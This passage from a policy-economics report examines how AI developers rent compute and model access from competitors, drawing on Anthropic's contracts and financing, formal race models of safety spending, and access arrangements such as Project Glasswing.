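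| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These long cloud contracts put the risk of weak demand on the buyer. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Google's capacity by 2033, it would still owe the remaining $41.3 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have made no similar commitment. The suppliers bear the risk of building late, since they earn the money only as they deliver capacity. In return for its fixed bill, Anthropic gets chips that a competitor cannot reclaim at three months' notice.

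If Anthropic paused training for six weeks, it would save little by leaving its rented chips idle, because it would still owe the minimum payment. But it could use them to run safety tests or serve customers.

A developer can rely less on its rivals for compute by leasing the parts of a data centre separately. Under Anthropic's version, called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and operations, while Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic does this partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf.

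Leasing leaves the equipment on other companies' books. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The largest are with the chipmaker Broadcom, for chips that Google designed, so Anthropic would still rely on a competitor's technology even though Google would not be the lessor.

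If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders and the chipmaker Broadcom would share the loss. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that after a default Broadcom would cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding sum. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion.

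Anthropic would face a different risk, that the data centre never opens. Some of its partners depend on loans they have not yet secured. Without that money they can't deliver the data centre, even if they want to keep Anthropic as a customer.

Some suppliers also invest in the developers that rent from them. The developer spends much of the money on the investor's compute, so the investor in effect pays for part of its stake with computing power. By October 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. Anthropic has since arranged financing of up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, part of which depends on leases or on equipment coming into use.

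A developer may give up equity in return for finance, as Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom shows. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom at 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. An investor in this position could lose both a customer and the value of its stake, which should make it slower to cut off supply. It can still refuse later instalments if the developer does not meet the conditions. The later section on concentration discusses what such stakes mean for control of the industry.

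Developers may soon be able to insure themselves against changes in rental prices without renting chips in advance. The data company Silicon Data began publishing an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2025, and financial firms have started to build futures on such indices. Suppose a developer will need 10,000 chips for a month next year, or 7.3 million chip-hours, and buys futures at $3 per chip-hour. If the index is at $4 when that month comes, the developer receives $7.3 million, which offsets its higher rent. If the index is at $2, the developer pays $7.3 million but its rent is lower.

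A cash-settled future on H100 rental prices moves the price risk to the trader on the other side. It delivers no chips, so there is no supply for anyone to cut off, but the payment does not help much if a developer's compute provider has just given notice and there are no other chips to rent. It would also be an imperfect hedge for Anthropic, which runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips, because their rental prices may not follow the H100's.

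### Why a competitor sells, and why it may refuse

SpaceX told investors that the deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity", and Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. Alderson suspects that demand for Grok, xAI's model, had fallen well short of the company's projections. That is a guess, but it would explain why a developer was willing to lease a whole data centre to a direct competitor.

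The rent was also attractive to SpaceX. At the original prices, Anthropic and Google together would pay it $2.17 billion a month. Alderson estimates that this would take about 18 months to cover the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centres. His calculation leaves out running costs and the falling value of the chips, and assumes that neither tenant leaves. Even so, few other uses of an ageing data centre could bring in as much money.

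Alderson also considers less straightforward motives. SpaceX was about to sell shares, and Google, already a large shareholder in SpaceX, stood to gain from a higher valuation. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court and may have liked the idea of strengthening its main rival. These motives need not be the whole explanation, because there was a real shortage of chips.

Owning part of Anthropic gives Google and Amazon another reason to supply it. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in the third quarter of 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, recorded $10.7 billion of gains on shareholdings, partly from Anthropic. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google's own models, Google loses a sale but recovers some of the money through compute rent and a more valuable stake.

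However, a company cannot use the chips it rents out, so every large rental to Anthropic leaves Google with less compute for its other cloud customers and its own research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that compute shortages limited the company's cloud revenue. Google's researchers are short of compute too. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after telling a team that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project.

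Meta's refusal shows that a developer cannot always rent compute from a competitor, even if it is willing to pay. Meta has not made its reasons public, so the refusal could reflect its own need for chips as easily as a wish to hold back a rival.

### Scarcity and its cost to Anthropic

The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis quoted in Hindustan Times. Chips normally get cheaper as newer ones arrive, and the H100 dates from 2022, so the rise points to a severe shortage. Cloud companies now often ask customers to commit for several years and pay up to 30 percent of the money in advance. Some also want a guarantor who will pay if a start-up cannot.

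Scarcity of compute hurts smaller companies most. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed only 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. Others have turned to unreliable providers, including some without proper security. This is one way scarcity can directly make AI less safe, because a thief who copies a model from a poorly secured data centre can remove its safeguards. Some companies also reserve more capacity than they need as a precaution, which leaves less for everyone else.

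Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and in the third quarter of 2026 it had not booked enough. By the company's own account, reported in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it therefore bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Its total bill for compute and infrastructure rose 77 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47 percent.

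Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The $5.0 billion is the whole cost of the short-term compute, and Anthropic did not say how much of it was extra. But spending just over 11 percent less on that compute would have erased the loss, if revenue had stayed the same.

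Anthropic did not name the supplier either. SpaceX received $5.03 billion from its largest customer in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but does not say that the two figures refer to the same money. If they do, nearly all of Anthropic's expensive emergency compute came from a competitor.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, but SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic had committed by November 10 to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about half due by the end of 2030. A filing eight days earlier put the total at $895.4 billion, of which Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion within a year. About $213.8 billion of that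 total depended on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or on contracts that could still be ended.

Anthropic is counting on growth to meet commitments on this scale. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, so a year at that pace would bring in slightly less than the $69.8 billion due. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and then raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, so it can pay for now. If growth stalled, though, managers would have to cut spending that no contract protects, which could include safety research.

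### Rented compute and safety work

No developer has published the share of its rented compute that goes to safety work. Anthropic's disclosures come closest. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company treats all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

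Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so the share of its research compute that goes to safety is a fair guide to how rented chips are used. It reported a share of 6 percent for one week in July. Applying that share to the $5.93 billion gives roughly $360 million over six months. This figure is very rough, because one week may not represent half a year and the two sources may define research differently.

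The SpaceX chips in Memphis are mostly used to serve subscribers, according to The Deep Dive. The deal may still have helped safety research, because in a shared pool these chips can take over customers' requests and free other chips for researchers, who may use them for safety or for stronger models. Comparing safety's share of the whole pool before and after the deal would help show its effect, but Anthropic has published no figure from before May.

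It is also unclear whether any of these contracts sets conditions on safety, because the public terms cover only price, capacity, dates and cancellation. Cloud companies generally forbid illegal uses of their services, but such a rule does not require a developer to test its models or spend anything on making them safer.

Musk attached an informal condition. After meeting Anthropic's leaders, he wrote that nobody had "set off my evil detector" and that Claude would probably be good as long as they kept examining themselves critically. This social media remark isn't binding, but SpaceX would not need a safety clause to act on it, because from early 2027 it can give notice for any reason. Google and Amazon have signed for seven and ten years, so they would probably need a written safety condition before they could threaten to withdraw over an unsafe model. If SpaceX gave notice and cited safety,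 though, Anthropic would have no way to tell whether SpaceX was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for Grok.

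## How cheaper or scarcer compute changes safety spending

A developer that can rent more chips, or rent them for less, can do more safety research and build stronger models at the same time. Its rivals may then change their plans. Nobody has measured how these reactions play out among AI developers, so the evidence comes from formal models of what self-interested companies would do under stated assumptions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build the first advanced AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Each team is assigned a level of ability, so the price of chips plays no part. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled developers that buy their compute, so they could study how a change in its price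 affects safety.

### The compute-pricing model

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance, meaning how capable its AI is, and an amount Xs to make that AI safe. Its performance, p, is

p = B·Xp^β.

B measures how good the developer is at turning compute into performance. The exponent β (beta) sets how strongly performance responds to extra compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. The developer's safety, s, is

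s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ).

A and α (alpha) play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance. θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so it is the model's version of the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is 0, a stronger AI is no harder to make safe. θ could be negative in a market such as self-driving cars, where few people would buy a car that performed well but was unsafe.

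The number s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so the probability of this is s/(1 + s). If s is 9, the odds are nine to one and the probability is 90 percent. In the main version of the model, each developer can independently cause a disaster, so two developers with these odds have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, chance of avoiding one. In a second version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

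A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If it makes 6 units of performance and its only rival makes 4, it has a 60 percent chance. The prize is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer a further amount d. Writing σ (sigma) for the chance that nobody causes a disaster, a developer in the main version expects to earn

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

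Harm to the public influences the developer only if liability or lost business makes it part of d. The contest also makes the two uses of compute compete with each other, because safety compute protects the prize for whoever wins it, while performance compute helps the developer win.

Many experiments support the assumption that performance rises with compute in roughly this way. For safety, Jensen and colleagues could cite only a few results from 2021 and 2022.

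### When compute gets cheaper for everyone

Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ).

Now suppose a developer multiplies all its compute by c and keeps the same split between safety and performance. The safety compute multiplies s by c^α. The performance compute multiplies it by c^(−θβ), because a stronger AI is harder to make safe. Together they multiply s by

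c^(α − θβ).

More compute therefore makes the developer safer if α is greater than θβ, and less safe if α is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, two identical developers each start with s = 9, and both get four times as much compute.

| θ | s is multiplied by | New s | Chance that one developer causes no disaster | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 | 4.5 | 82% | 67% |
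| 1 | 4^0 = 1 | 9 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 4^0.25 ≈ 1.41 | 12.7 | 93% | 86% |

Safety compute quadruples in every row, but the chance of a disaster rises from 19 to 33 percent when θ is 2 and falls to 14 percent when θ is 0.5.

These figures hold the split fixed, but real developers would change it. In the main version of the model, with two identical developers, each one's best choice satisfies

Xs/Xp = (α/β) × g/(¼ − θg), where g = (½ + d)/(1 + s).

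The numerator of g is what a developer loses in a disaster, which is its even chance of the prize plus the extra loss d. When s falls, g rises, and each developer moves some compute from performance to safety. The next table shows what happens if the price of compute falls by three quarters and d is zero, so that a developer loses only its chance of the prize in a disaster.

| θ | Safety's share of compute, before and after | Chance of no disaster, before and after |
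|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% → 35% | 81% → 76% |
| 0.5 | 18% → 15% | 81% → 85% |

The changes go in the same direction as with a fixed split but are smaller. When θ is 2, each developer uses nearly five times as much compute for safety, yet a disaster is still more likely than before. To keep the odds at nine to one with four times the compute, a developer would have to raise safety's share from 25 to 48 percent, which would reduce its chance of winning too much. So if Anthropic raised the share of research compute it uses for safety above the 6 percent it reported, that would not prove that its models had become safer.

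The first of Jensen and colleagues' four main claims is that, when developers are identical and all pay the same price, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is smaller. (The wording in the paper's introduction suggests the reverse, but the formal claim and the derivation agree with the version here.) Scarcity can therefore improve safety even while developers do less safety research, because it also holds back performance.

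In Gan's model of how a developer divides its compute, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety, regardless of the amount. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that keeps giving safety 5 percent will be giving it twice as much compute after six months, but Gan assumes that this doesn't produce safety knowledge any faster. More compute does speed up capability research. Under that assumption, cheaper compute brings stronger models sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control them.

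The wording of a safety commitment also affects whether it keeps up as compute gets cheaper. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. If a company's total compute later grows fourfold, 20 percent of the old total is only 5 percent of the new one.

### When only one developer gets a discount

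Cloud companies often charge AI developers different prices, and a government could subsidise compute for one developer and not another. Jensen and colleagues' second claim is that a large enough discount for a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wants, provided that a disaster harms developers beyond the loss of the prize. Once its rivals can barely compete, the favoured developer gains little from more performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. However, as the discount grows, safety gets worse before it improves, unless θ is low. The claim also depends on a fixed prize. If a stronger AI is worth more even to a developer without rivals, that developer still has a reason to put compute into performance.

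The third claim compares giving a discount to a more productive developer, one with a higher B, with giving it to a less productive one. If every developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is safer to help the less productive developer, which would otherwise fall further behind and neglect safety to keep up. When θ is high enough, it is safer to help the more productive one, because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1. In one example, where the leader is twice as productive and the discount halves the price of compute, giving no discount to anyone is safest when θ is very high.

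The fourth claim only partly supports helping the developer that takes safety most seriously. Jensen and colleagues suppose that developers disagree about A, that is, about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far harder than the other does, helping that developer is better. When the disagreement is milder, helping the more careful developer can be the worse choice. The claim also fails if every developer can cause a disaster.

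A moderate discount on compute for a careful developer can make disaster more likely if its rival responds by cutting safety. Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival each start with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, and the careful one gets cheaper chips. It spends some of the gain on performance and some on safety, which raises its odds to twelve to one. The rival now has a smaller chance of winning, so it moves compute from safety to performance, and its odds fall to five to one. The careful developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to 92 percent, but the rival's falls from 90 to 83 percent, so the chance that both avoid it falls from 81 to 77 percent. The careful developer would need odds of about 35 to one to offset the rival's cuts.

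Giving the same discount to the less careful developer might work better. If the discount put that developer ahead, it would be under less pressure to cut corners, and the more careful developer would be less likely to sacrifice safety to catch up. When Jensen and colleagues define the more careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, they find that helping the less careful one is safer under many assumptions.

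In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that price changes alone are not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much better. The supplier would have to be able to check the condition. Gan points out that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A discount tied to test results would therefore be easier to enforce than one that requires the customer to use a fixed share of its compute for safety.

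### How much weight the four claims can bear

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically because their model is too complex for a mathematical proof. Their program starts with a guess at each developer's choices and repeatedly replaces each choice with the best reply to the others until nothing changes. They checked each claim at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those that seemed most plausible, so a claim that held at every value they tried could still fail at others.

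The model also fixes the number of developers, so none can enter or leave the race. This is a serious gap for a study of prices, since cheap compute might attract start-ups and scarce compute might force small developers to close. New developers need not join the race at once, though. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that choose when to release an AI that might prove unsafe. They expect firms to release too early, in order to win customers before a rival does, when the AI is fairly likely to be safe. If the danger is somewhat greater, they expect too few firms to enter, because a firm may hold back so that its rival's release reveals the dangers.

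Compute that serves paying customers, the other possible source of compute for safety, is also left out. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less if the compute comes from capability research instead, once that research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes its safety work and its own use of Claude, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that Anthropic could move compute from capability research to safety research with fairly little loss to its customers.

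### How the number of competitors changes the answer

In a newer model, the effect of extra compute depends on how many developers are racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe that harms everyone.

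They find that below a critical number of firms, firms can expect AGI to be good for them on balance, and giving every firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely if AGI arrives. Above that number, firms expect AGI to be bad for them but race anyway, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. More resources bring AGI sooner in both cases.

The effect can reverse, as in a simplified version with made-up numbers. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 50 if there is one. A firm that puts all its resources into speed has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and one that puts half into speed has a 25 percent chance. Firms discount the future at a rate equal to the rate at which one firm would reach AGI if it put all its original resources into speed.

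| Number of firms | Average gain or loss per firm when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | The same chance after every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +20 | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 | −7 | 35.2% | 35.4% |

With two firms, AGI is worth having, so each firm has a reason to hurry. Doubling their resources brings AGI closer whatever they do, so hurrying saves less time and safety becomes a better use of the money. With six firms, each would prefer AGI to come later, which gives it a reason to hold back. But when all six have more resources, one firm's restraint delays AGI by less, so each puts slightly more into speed.

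The six firms keep racing because dropping out would not protect them. A firm that quits still loses 50 if a rival causes a catastrophe, and it gives up its chance at the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article about the research from her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). The same reasoning could explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of AGI while spending billions to build it, although commercial ambition would explain the spending too.

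In the simplified version, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe, here 2 + 100/50 = 4. If the loss were ten times the prize, the critical number would be 2.1, and three firms would be too many for extra resources to help. The formula depends on the simple assumptions above, so we cannot use it to tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

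In the 2026 model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the danger, but in a model that one of the three economists published a year earlier, firms are most reckless when there are two of them. In that earlier model, from Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, firms choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and the least restricted version determines the danger to all of them. The reward for loosening the restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This factor is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. A policy that relies on the number of developers therefore needs evidence about how they compete. A merger is the most direct way to reduce the number, but it also concentrates control of the industry.

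### A promise to assist and an ordinary lease

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to the very large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' second claim. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to individual agreements, but said it would typically step aside once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

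If the two were the only developers in the race, the compute-pricing model would strongly support this promise. The remaining developer would be certain to win, so extra performance would no longer improve its chances and OpenAI's compute could go to safety. The promise also avoids the main danger of a moderate discount, because the rival that might have cut corners has agreed to stop competing.

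The case for OpenAI stopping and lending its chips to another developer is much weaker if several others are still in the race. The rest would face a stronger leader and might cut back on safety to keep up. To them, the assistance would look like a moderate discount for a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more favourable, since it makes a catastrophe less likely when fewer firms share the same resources. But in Polborn's earlier model, the level of caution that firms can sustain depends only on the firm that values winning most, so OpenAI's departure would change little if that firm stayed.

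The other developers would also have to believe that OpenAI had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can each halt development permanently. The danger ends only when both have halted. If each firm finds out immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a predictable point. If each finds out slowly enough, they may race forever, because neither wants to stop first. A developer could announce a halt and keep improving an internal model, so outside inspection would make a promise to halt more valuable.

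Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a rival's existing technology gives the remaining firm a reason to keep improving its own. On that assumption, the remaining firm's incentive to improve depends on whether OpenAI would withdraw its products or only stop developing new ones, and the phrase "stop competing" could mean either.

It is doubtful whether the promise still guides OpenAI. The charter was still on the company's website in mid-2026, so OpenAI seems not to have formally withdrawn the promise. But it published new principles that April, and Euronews (2026) reported that they do not mention stepping aside for another project. The promise was hard to enforce even in 2018, because the charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI.

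By September 2026 OpenAI was publicly calling for the AI race to slow down (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI would give up less in a slowdown that binds everyone than by leaving the race on its own. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules partly because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model also partly supports acting alone, because a firm that credibly commits to a slower pace can lead its competitors to slow down as well.

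A commercial lease has a different effect because the company renting out its chips stays in the race, as xAI did after SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic paid for the chips, but if it could not have found as many elsewhere, the lease worked like a discount for one developer. The effect on safety would depend on θ, whether the deal widened or narrowed the gap between the leading developers, and how their rivals responded.

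Rent could also give the supplier a reason to care about safety. If an AI disaster would end SpaceX's income from Anthropic, SpaceX has more to lose from a disaster than it did before the lease. In the compute-pricing model, this larger loss is a higher d, which raises the amount a developer is willing to spend on safety. The effect is probably modest here, because the notice period is short and SpaceX cannot count on years of rent.

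### What researchers would have to measure

The most important unknown is θ, which no study has estimated for the disasters these models describe. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at a similar rate as they got larger. That is mildly encouraging about θ, but the experiment tested for harmful answers in conversation, which may have little to do with whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

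Researchers could test the scaling rule without agreeing on a unit of performance, because the rule depends only on α and the product θβ. They could train a series of models with increasing capability compute, give each the same amount of safety compute, and measure the odds that it passes tests for dangerous behaviour. If quadrupling capability compute cut those odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1, θβ would be 0.5. They could then vary one model's safety compute to estimate α. If quadrupling it doubled the odds, α would also be 0.5, and increasing both kinds of compute by the same factor would leave safety unchanged. Separate estimates of θ and β would still matter for predicting how rivals respond, since β also affects how much a developer gains in the race by buying more chips.

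Failing a test is only a proxy for causing a disaster, and the relationship between the two could change in models stronger than any yet trained. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurements on each new generation of models, using several kinds of test. If θβ were well above α on most tests, a deal that gave every developer more compute would probably need a safety condition to avoid making disaster more likely.

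Rivals' responses are harder to study because no experiment can randomly assign discounts to frontier developers. But large leases begin on known dates, so if developers reported their safety compute and test results every month, researchers could see whether a company's competitors cut their safety work after it gained a large supply of chips. Researchers would need to look at several deals, because a model release at the same time could confuse the comparison.

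## Giving competitors access to models

A developer that rents chips from a rival still has to train its own model, while one that buys model access can use a model the rival has already trained. The best models can now write software and help with experiments, so selling access is risky because the buyer can use it to build its own next model faster.

### Grades of access

Most business customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The model stays on the supplier's computers, so the customer cannot copy it directly and the supplier can cut the connection. The supplier also decides how new a model to offer, how many requests it refuses and how closely to watch its use.

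| Grade of access | Who usually gets it | What they can use | Main risk to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid public use | Anyone who accepts the terms | The released model with its safeguards | A rival builds a competing product with it |
| Early use | Selected partners | A model that the public cannot use yet | A partner leaks or misuses it |
| Use with safeguards reduced or removed | Safety testers and security teams | Answers that the public version would refuse | A thief takes over a tester's account |
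| Use of internal models | The developer's own staff | The developer's best research tools | Rivals catch up |

A developer's paying customers may be using a much weaker model than its staff. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its public model Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days earlier the company had announced an "automated research intern". A rival that paid for Astra would not have had the tool OpenAI's researchers were using.

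Developers have no common standard for these grades of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that some security researchers do not fully understand what kind of access they have.

### Terms that forbid building a rival

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also forbid reverse engineering. A company that develops its own models can still buy access to Claude, because the ban covers only certain uses. Read literally, though, the ban could stop an engineer at a rival developer from asking Claude to fix a bug in training software.

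The terms also bar customers from training a competing model on Claude's answers, even though customers own them. The ban is meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones.

A high price would do little to prevent distillation. In April 2026 Anthropic set a price of $125 per million tokens (pieces of words) for the output of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. At that price, a billion tokens of answers would cost $125,000, plus the charge for the questions. If a competitor's model trained on those answers learned the original's careful behaviour as well as its abilities, the competitor would benefit from some of the first developer's safety work. But the model might learn only the abilities, which would produce another strong model with weaker safeguards.

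Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies of training on Claude without permission, according to a headline that appears with minimaxir's *Anthropic Cuts Off OpenAI's Access to Claude Over Terms Violation*. The accusation suggests that Anthropic doubts its contract is enough to prevent this, but it comes from a competitor and doesn't show how common the practice is.

Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking these rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. That is a third of the notice SpaceX must give Anthropic, but a developer that loses access to a rival's model can often switch to another within days.

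Anthropic relied on these terms in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over OpenAI staff's use of Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's reply that companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, a company that makes coding tools, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

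Both companies' accounts could be true, because the same test can serve both safety and product development. If OpenAI gives GPT-5 and Claude the same programming tasks, it may learn which model writes code with dangerous flaws and where GPT-5 needs to improve to win customers. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but this left Anthropic to decide which tests qualified. Neither company has published figures that would show whether OpenAI did less safety testing as a result.

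### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan a general release because attackers might misuse the model. Instead, it offered access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business among the launch partners, but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

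Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the model's dangers without access to it.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, and said that checking and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. The head start would therefore help only if the partners could repair their software in time. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a programme with three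 levels of access, which lets approved security teams use its newest models with fewer automatic blocks.

This kind of release can reduce the safety tax on holding back a dangerous model, because the developer recovers part of the cost by selling it to carefully chosen defenders. Anthropic can also help a competitor without giving up its lead in research. It gave Google access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in Google's software, which is different from permission to use Mythos to build the next Gemini.

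Anthropic also benefits from choosing who gets access. RUSI notes that some people saw the release as a publicity stunt, and *The “Safety” Cartel* reports a legal objection that the exclusive access may restrain trade, which the section on competition law discusses. Glasswing is good evidence that a developer will share a dangerous model with some competitors for defence, but weak evidence that developers will share models with rivals that want to use them for research.

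Governments can also withdraw access. On June 12 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those it employs. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid compliance problems. A developer that relied on a rival's model for safety tests could therefore lose access suddenly, even if the two companies were on good terms.

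### Internal model transparency

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would let rivals' researchers use a developer's internal models as soon as the developer's own staff do. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research by using each model to help build a stronger one.

In the proposal's hypothetical example, Google DeepMind specialises in science and Anthropic in coding. DeepMind's model, Gemini, earns an A in scientific research and a B− in coding. Anthropic trains Claude to an A− in coding, then uses it to build a new Claude that earns an A+ in scientific research, beating DeepMind in its own speciality. If a lead in coding can become a lead in any other subject, a developer that neglects coding risks being overtaken in its own field.

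Under the proposed rule, DeepMind would be able to use the same Claude as Anthropic. It could also collect better data on scientific research than Anthropic has, without having to share it. With equal tools and better data, DeepMind would build the better scientific model, although Anthropic had paid for the coding tool. Each developer would foresee this and spend less on coding tools. The author expects AI progress to slow as a result, even without a rule limiting its speed.

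A made-up example shows how the rule changes a developer's return. Suppose developer A can build a coding tool at a cost of 60. If only A can use it, the research advantage is worth 70 to A, and selling a public version later brings in another 30. If A has to share the tool with developer B, the research advantage falls to 10, which A keeps because its staff know the tool best.

| Situation | Research advantage | Sales to customers | Fee from B | Profit after the cost of 60 |
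|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the tool to itself | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| A shares it for free | 10 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| A shares it for free, but customers pay more | 10 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| A shares it and B pays a fee | 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

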